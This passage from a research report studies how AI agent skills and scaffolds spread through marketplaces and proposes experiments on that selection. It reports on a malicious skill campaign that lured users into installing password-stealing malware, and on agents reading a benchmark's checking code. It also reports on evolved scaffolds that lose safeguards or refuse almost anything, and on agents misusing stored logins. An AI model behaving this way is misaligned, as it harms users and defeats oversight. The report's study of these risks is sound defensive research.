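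Il Sole 24 Ore interprets the decision to retire the format as a design change, in which one general assistant loads skills and tools as needed. A company with a hundred GPTs connected to the same customer database would no longer have to set up that connection a hundred times. The quality of any one GPT had little to do with the decision.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* (2023) reports that OpenAI emailed plugin developers in December 2023 and asked them to turn their work into GPTs. Plugins were an earlier way to connect ChatGPT to outside code, and some of the developers considered them the better product.

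Microsoft retired a similar format even faster. ZDNET's *Microsoft scraps Copilot Pro GPT Builder after just 3 months* reports that the company planned to delete all GPTs in its consumer Copilot in July 2024, about four months after launching the tool for building them. Microsoft cited its product strategy, though ZDNET suspected the tool might have failed to catch on. Low demand can be a fair reason to drop a format, but doing so removes the good GPTs as well as the bad ones.

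Google is taking a different approach to retiring Gems, its custom versions of the Gemini assistant, which it is replacing with skills. *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (McNeal, 2026) reports that skills were to start reaching Workspace customers on 5 October and the Gemini app on 13 October, and that Google would move Gems into the app's settings on 17 November. Support for Gems ends in November 2026 for personal accounts, March 2027 for businesses and June 2027 for schools, according to Digital Trends' *Google Gemini now lets you turn repeated workflows into reusable Skills*.

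Google plans to convert existing Gems into skills automatically. If it does, every Gem will leave exactly one descendant, so the selection term will be zero. Even abandoned Gems will be carried over, along with any bad instructions in them. Any change in behaviour will come from the conversion, because the same text may work differently when Gemini loads it only for certain tasks.

Moving an agent to a new platform can also separate its instructions from the limits on what it can do. OpenAI closed Agent Builder, a visual editor for agents, on 30 November. Users can export an agent as code and have ChatGPT recreate it, but they have to set up the connected apps, logins and permissions again, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder*. An agent that was safe because its permissions were narrow could end up with the same instructions and broader access.

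### What stores check

To list a plugin in OpenAI's directory, a developer has to verify their identity, fix every problem an automated scan finds, and pass a review. OpenAI also tells developers whose plugins include an MCP server to test that each tool asks for the intended confirmation before it changes or destroys anything. If reviewers enforce this, the store is selecting directly for agents that ask first, while skill users show little sign of selecting for this.

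OpenAI accepts skills packaged for Claude Code and converts the package's description file to its own format. Developers have to replace unnecessary mentions of Claude with neutral wording such as "the model". They also have to remove hooks before they submit a plugin to the public directory. The directory screens plugins for safety, but this rule could remove a safeguard, because some developers use hooks to block dangerous commands automatically.

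Claude marketplace listings and approvals do not transfer to other stores, so a developer can reuse a skill's text in a new store but must get the skill listed and approved again. This duplicates work for honest developers, but it also means that a bad skill approved by one store doesn't automatically get into another.

ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, began with far weaker checks, and almost anyone with a GitHub account could publish a skill. In early February 2026, the company Koi Security reported that it had examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It traced 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, but included instructions for users to install a "prerequisite" that was password-stealing malware.

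Within about a week, OpenClaw had added a way for users to report skills and had begun sending uploads to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. ClawHub approves skills that the scan finds harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans skills daily, which can catch threats that earlier scans missed. OpenClaw warned that scanning would still miss some attacks, particularly harmful instructions in ordinary language. Fake prerequisites are also hard to detect because the malware is on an outside website, and the only harmful thing in the skill folder may be a link to it.

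Registries such as skills.sh and SkillsMP have less control, because they mostly index skills that stay in their authors' GitHub repositories. A registry can remove a listing, but the files remain online, where people can still copy them. An author can also change a skill after the registry has checked it. Only GitHub or the repository's owner can delete the original, and copies in other people's repositories usually remain.

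Employers screen scaffolds too. Administrators of ChatGPT workspaces can restrict employees' use of GPTs from outside the company to approved ones, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. They can also disable a plugin, let people install it, or install it for the whole workspace, and since October they can do this for 25 plugins at a time. One administrator can therefore block a risky plugin for thousands of people or install it for all of them.

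### Whom should auditors check first?

Nobody can read 1.6 million skills, so an auditor has to decide where to start. Seddik used the dated copy network to compare ways of choosing. The comparison is a calculation on historical data, and no one actually carried out the audits. It worked as follows:

1. Take only the records from before 1 April 2026.
2. Fit the model described earlier, which predicts which repositories people will copy from.
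3. Rank the repositories by the model's score and pick the top 100.
4. Assume that an audit removes all the skills flagged as high-risk from those repositories.
5. Count how many of the high-risk adoptions after 1 April this would have prevented, including copies of copies.

Auditing the 100 repositories the model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later high-risk adoptions, compared with 0.5% for the 100 with the most stars. The model also did better than star counts when Seddik moved the dividing date to 1 March or 1 May. Auditors don't necessarily need the model, because the number of past copies also predicts future copying far better than stars do.

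A single audit of 100 repositories could have prevented only about a quarter of the high-risk adoptions, even if the auditor had known in advance what people would copy. The model achieved about 60% of that maximum. Roughly half of the high-risk adoptions involved new skills, which an audit on 1 April could not have removed. Repeated audits should do better, because new skills take weeks to reach most of their adopters, which gives auditors time to find them.

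The 14.9% figure is probably too high for a real audit. It assumes that people who can't get a skill from one repository won't get it from another, although popular skills exist in many places. Seddik's method also often counts copies taken from the original author as copies from a catalogue, and cleaning up the catalogue would not have stopped those. Still, 14.9% is so far above 0.5% that past copying is clearly the better place to start.

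The number of high-risk adoptions prevented is also an imperfect measure of harm prevented, because many flagged skills are legitimate. An auditor who removed every skill with a script would delete a lot of useful work. A more careful auditor would remove fewer skills and prevent fewer of the adoptions that Seddik counts, but might prevent nearly as much harm.

An audit helps people who haven't copied the skill yet much more than those who already have. Git doesn't link a copied skill folder to its source, so the person who copied it gets no notice when the author fixes a flaw. Only about a fifth of copies follow a later edit of their source. Of the groups of identical copies that Seddik tracked, only 4.0% ever had all their copies move to the same new version together.

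### Four ways to intervene

Store operators and developers can intervene at different points in the process.

| Lever | What it acts on | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful scaffolds | Survival | Reviewers' time, and useful skills removed by mistake | Copies survive elsewhere, and authors can upload again |
| Rank safer scaffolds higher | Exposure | Measuring safety, and showing users less of what they want | Authors will optimise for the measure, and people who copy from GitHub never see the ranking |
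| Replace copies with versioned references | Heredity | Running a service that stores and delivers every version | One bad update can reach everyone |
| Ship stricter defaults | The starting population | Interruptions and broken scripts | Users can switch the restrictions off |

Removal works best for malware and poorly for powerful but legitimate skills, because almost no one loses anything useful when a store deletes a skill that steals passwords. Removing a skill quickly matters more than removing it thoroughly, since deleting the original does little once hundreds of repositories have copied it.

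Ranking can have a large effect because popular items attract more users, as in the music experiments. But visitors who saw the inverted ranking downloaded fewer songs overall, so a store that promotes safe but mediocre skills should expect some people to leave or use the store less. This loss would be small if the store used safety only to choose between skills that work about equally well.

Seddik recommends versioned references. A project would record a skill's name and version instead of copying its files, and the agent would fetch the skill from a known source. If 1,000 projects use a skill with a dangerous flaw and the author fixes it, about 210 of the copies would get the fix at present. All 1,000 projects would get it if they used references that updated automatically.

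But if an attacker took over the author's account, the malicious update would also reach all 1,000. Pinning each project to a fixed version prevents this but also delays good fixes. Package managers for ordinary software often combine pinned versions with warnings about known flaws, and skill registries could do the same. The roughly one in four adopters who edit a skill would still need their own copy, but that copy could include a record of its source. Researchers could also use these records to trace who copied from whom.

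Stricter defaults apply even to people who never visit a store, and they limit what a bad skill can do once installed. But users undo defaults that annoy them, as most Claude Code users did with approval prompts. Limits that rarely interrupt users, such as Codex's sandbox, should last longer.

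## How could an experiment reproduce this selection?

Every real marketplace has run only once, so it's hard to separate users' preferences from luck, bundling and developers' decisions. An experiment could start the same small market many times and change one condition at a time, as the music experiments did. Researchers have already built most of the parts this needs, though usually to improve agents rather than to study markets.

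### Experiments that already evolve scaffolds

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, evolved the scaffold of Monet, Salesforce's agent, without changing the model. Their loop works as follows:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of scaffolds, usually the one whose lineage has improved most.
2. Examine the parent's runs and propose a small addition to its prompts, skills, tools or control code.
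3. Run the edited scaffold several times on each task.
4. Accept it as a possible parent only if ΣΔₜ > 0 and Σmax(−Δₜ, 0) ≤ *δ*. Here Δₜ is the change in its success rate on task *t*, and *δ* is the total loss that the researchers tolerate.
5. Test it again before it can steer the search, and try merging scaffolds that solve different tasks.

A child that solves one task 60 percentage points more often and a second task 20 points less often passes step 4 if *δ* is at least 0.2.

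On 1,260 browser tasks not used in the selection, Monet's success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. Runs that used forbidden shortcuts, such as reading the benchmark's checking code, fell from 293 to 17. On another benchmark, the score on the training tasks reached 100%, but successes on 41 new tasks rose only from 25 to 28, which could be chance. A market experiment would likewise need test tasks that had no influence on what people copied.

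In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) selected scaffolds for safety as well as capability. They started with seven hand-designed multi-agent scaffolds. In each of 20 generations, their program grouped similar scaffolds and kept those that no other member of the group beat on both capability and safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote ten new scaffolds, each by editing one of the kept scaffolds or combining two.

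The 79.4% safety gain that Rosser and Foerster report is relative. The safest starting scaffold responded safely to 40.8% of a set of harmful prompts, and the scaffolds chosen from three separate runs averaged 73.2% (86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%). The one with 86.0% was weak at reading comprehension, scoring 62.0 where the starting scaffolds scored 61.4 to 78.0. Evolution also found a scaffold that reached 95.2% but was much less helpful, because such scaffolds evolve to refuse almost anything. Safety improved only modestly when Rosser and Foerster selected only for capability, which is the version closest to a market whose users ignore safety.

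Both programs use a benchmark to select which scaffolds reproduce, and nearly every new scaffold is a deliberate attempt at improvement. In a market, users make the selection, they can see what others chose, and most of their copies are exact.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a market. It gave arithmetic problems to 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. Agents earned money for answering, and when one went bankrupt, a new agent took its place with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds when wrong answers cost money, but fell to 10% when only output tokens did, because the cheapest prompts told agents not to show their working.

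Wrong answers spread even though nobody had rewarded them, because brevity and error go together in this model. A permissive setting can spread along with a useful feature in much the same way. In *DarwinX*, the side effect was that the agent broke fewer rules as it got better. An experiment has to measure safety separately because selection for something else could improve or worsen it.

### Settings taken from real markets

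Most of the field values in this table come from Seddik's copy network and from Gao and colleagues' study of reused skills.

| Feature | In real markets | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit copied | Mostly catalogues and large bundles | A catalogue of ten skills, with the list of tools it pre-approves |
| Copy fidelity | About 75% of reused skills are nearly identical to the original | Three in four copies are exact |
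| Adopters who edit | They rarely change confirmation rules in skills, but many loosen their own settings | Users can do both, and the software logs each separately |
| Skewed transmission | A few sources supply most copies (*k* = 0.086) | Researchers check whether a similar skew appears |
| Popularity | Users can often see it, and much-copied sources attract more copies | The registry shows how many users have each catalogue |
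| Later updates | About a fifth of copies follow their source | One copy in five receives its source's next edit |
| Model | Providers replace it while the scaffold is in use | Fixed in the main runs, replaced halfway in extra runs |
| Fitness | Adoption | The number of copies, with no reward for safety |

### One possible design

The experiment could ask whether users who care about finished work and convenience make agents that ask for approval less common.

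1. Write 20 catalogues of office skills in ten matched pairs. One version in each pair asks before it deletes, sends or pays for anything. The other is identical except that it pre-approves those actions.
2. Give each catalogue to ten users, for a total of 200. All of them use the same model.
3. In each round, every user completes five tasks with the agent and answers any approval requests.
4. After each round, 50 users visit the registry and replace their catalogue with a copy of one they find there.
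5. After 20 rounds, run every surviving catalogue on held-out tasks, some of which contain traps, such as a clean-up job where the obvious command also deletes a file in use.
6. Repeat all of this in 20 separate "worlds" for each condition.

The matched pairs prevent permissive catalogues from starting with better skills than cautious ones. Starting with equal numbers also saves time. In a simulation by Lo and Zhao, the better-adapted lineage started as one individual in 10,000, and selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss from poor adaptation.

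Simulated users need a rule for choosing. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who imitated more successful peers' choice of model and style of prompting. A rule for this experiment could add convenience and popularity:

chance of copying catalogue *i* ∝ *n*ᵢ^*c* × exp(*a* *s*ᵢ − *b* *t*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of users who have the catalogue, *s* is its success rate and *t* is the minutes of attention it requires per task. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* set how much users care about success, their own time and popularity.

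Suppose that both versions succeed equally often, but approval requests take three minutes per task and *b* is 0.1. At equal popularity, a permissive catalogue is then 35% more likely to be copied. If *c* = 1, people copy in proportion to what others already have, and the permissive share would rise from 50% to about 81% in 20 rounds, ignoring luck and edits. If *c* = 0, it would level off at about 57%, because earlier choices would not influence new users. Seddik's estimate for bundles implies *c* = 1.64, at which an early lead can decide the result. That value may partly reflect the quality of the sources, so it is better used as an upper setting than as the standard one.

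Researchers should also vary how much asking before acting lowers the agent's task success. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) simulated an operations service in which one safeguard told the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it. In each generation, their program proposed removing a safeguard, and in one version it accepted the removal only if the agent then completed significantly more tasks. Protection against harmful deletions was lost in 1 of 18 runs when asking lowered task success by 8 percentage points or less, compared with 10 of 12 runs when it lowered success by 15 points or more.

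Unsafe actions must sometimes hurt the user too, or users will have no reason to avoid them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an environment that rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and observing a rule of conduct in the other 20%. A lineage that always puts the task first dies out the first time conduct is rewarded, because all its copies face the same conditions at once. In a real market, one user loses files while thousands of others notice nothing, so most accidents in the experiment should affect one user at a time.

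### Measuring harm

The software should record both whether the agent asked and whether harm followed, because selection could greatly change how often agents ask but barely change how often they cause harm. Suppose that permissive agents cause harm in 25% of the traps, and that cautious agents would attempt the same harmful actions but always ask first. If users rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, cautious agents would still cause harm in 21.6% of the traps. If the share of permissive agents then rose from 50% to 81%, the overall rate of harm would rise only from 23.3% to 24.4%.

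Logged actions, such as a deleted file, are a better measure than a model's opinion of a transcript. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points when the same questions were switched between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, each scored by the method it needs. Detecting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of its five exploratory findings.

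The sandbox and the logging must also be kept where neither users nor agents can edit them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends this for self-modifying agents in general, because an agent that can rewrite its scaffold may remove safety restrictions written there.

### Three controls

In the random-copying condition, users who switch receive a copy of a randomly chosen user's catalogue. This shows how far luck and editing can move the permissive share when preference plays no part. Luck alone would typically move it by about 10 percentage points in 20 rounds, and by more if a few catalogues supplied most of the copies. Averaging over 20 worlds reduces the typical error to about 2 points. To match the skew of the main runs, researchers can take the number of times each catalogue was copied there and randomly reassign those counts among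 the catalogues.

Pilgrim and colleagues included a similar control, in which the program chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The increase was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the model that reworded the prompts may have tended to make them more thorough. About half of the improvement under the accuracy rule might therefore have occurred without selection.

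To hide popularity, the registry lists the catalogues in random order without user counts. If popularity amplifies luck, the permissive share will differ less between worlds than in the main runs. If popularity compounds a real preference for convenience, the average permissive share will also be lower.

In the **safety-visible** condition, the registry shows each catalogue's rate of unsafe actions. If users then choose safer catalogues, the main problem in the ordinary market is missing information. If they don't, labels alone won't help much. The published rate should come from different tasks than the final measurement, or editors could improve the label without making the agent safer.

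### The common-garden test

Biologists collect plants from different places and grow them in one garden to see which differences remain when soil and weather are the same. Researchers would test scaffolds in a similar way, running the founding catalogues and their descendants with the same model, the same held-out tasks, empty memory and the same simulated person answering approval requests.

If the descendants cause more harm than their ancestors, the change comes from the copied text or its tool permissions. If agents became riskier during the experiment but the two groups behave alike in the garden, the cause is something else, such as users' own settings or the agents' memories. Adding these back one at a time would show which is responsible.

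Researchers need many runs per catalogue to estimate heritability in the garden, because random variation in the originals' scores makes the estimate too low.

### The transplant test

In a transplant test, researchers run each catalogue under several models. If the descendants are riskier than their ancestors under nearly all of them, the behaviour transfers with the scaffold. If the difference disappears or reverses when the model changes, it depends on the particular pairing of scaffold and model, as the sycophancy results for Opus and Llama did.

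So and colleagues ran a test of this kind with agents whose notes contained another user's login details. They ran scaffolds that were still safe under DeepSeek's model under a weaker one, Qwen3-30B. Agents misused the login details 0.4% of the time with scaffolds from runs that required a statistically significant improvement before deleting a safeguard, compared with 30% with scaffolds from runs with looser rules. DeepSeek's model could rely on either of two safeguards, so losing one made no visible difference. Qwen relied mostly on the one that named the owner of each login. Under two stronger models, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points.

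The two tests are most informative together:

| Common garden, original model | Transplant to other models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants are riskier | Riskier under most of them | The scaffold carries the behaviour |
| Descendants are riskier | No consistent difference | The change depends on the original model |
| No difference | Riskier under some of them | The scaffold lost a safeguard that the original model didn't need |
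| No difference | No difference | Any change during the experiment came from settings, memory or something else outside the catalogue |

### Would simulated users choose as people do?

The biggest threat to the experiment is that language models may simulate users poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all working with the same customer-service agent on the same 165 tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of resemblance to human users, on which people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

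The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and GPT-5.1 overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again. A patient simulated user might answer a hundred approval requests without complaint and keep a catalogue that a person would have abandoned, so the experiment would underestimate selection for permissive agents. These simulators ran on older models, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, instructions based on the human data lowered one simulator's overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6.

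*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were also worse substitutes for some groups, particularly speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Using several models as users would show whether a result depends on one of them, but all of them could be more patient than real users.

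Testers in Anthropic's approval experiment became less careful after many prompts. Simulated users who don't do the same are unsuitable for studying approval.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. In this experiment, a few hundred people could work with both versions of a matched pair and choose one to keep. Their choices would give a human estimate of *b*. Running all four conditions with people would take 16,000 participants, slightly more than the first music study had, and each would have to work for hours instead of listening to songs. Even then, participants using a made-up company's files would have less to lose than people who give an agent access to their own email.
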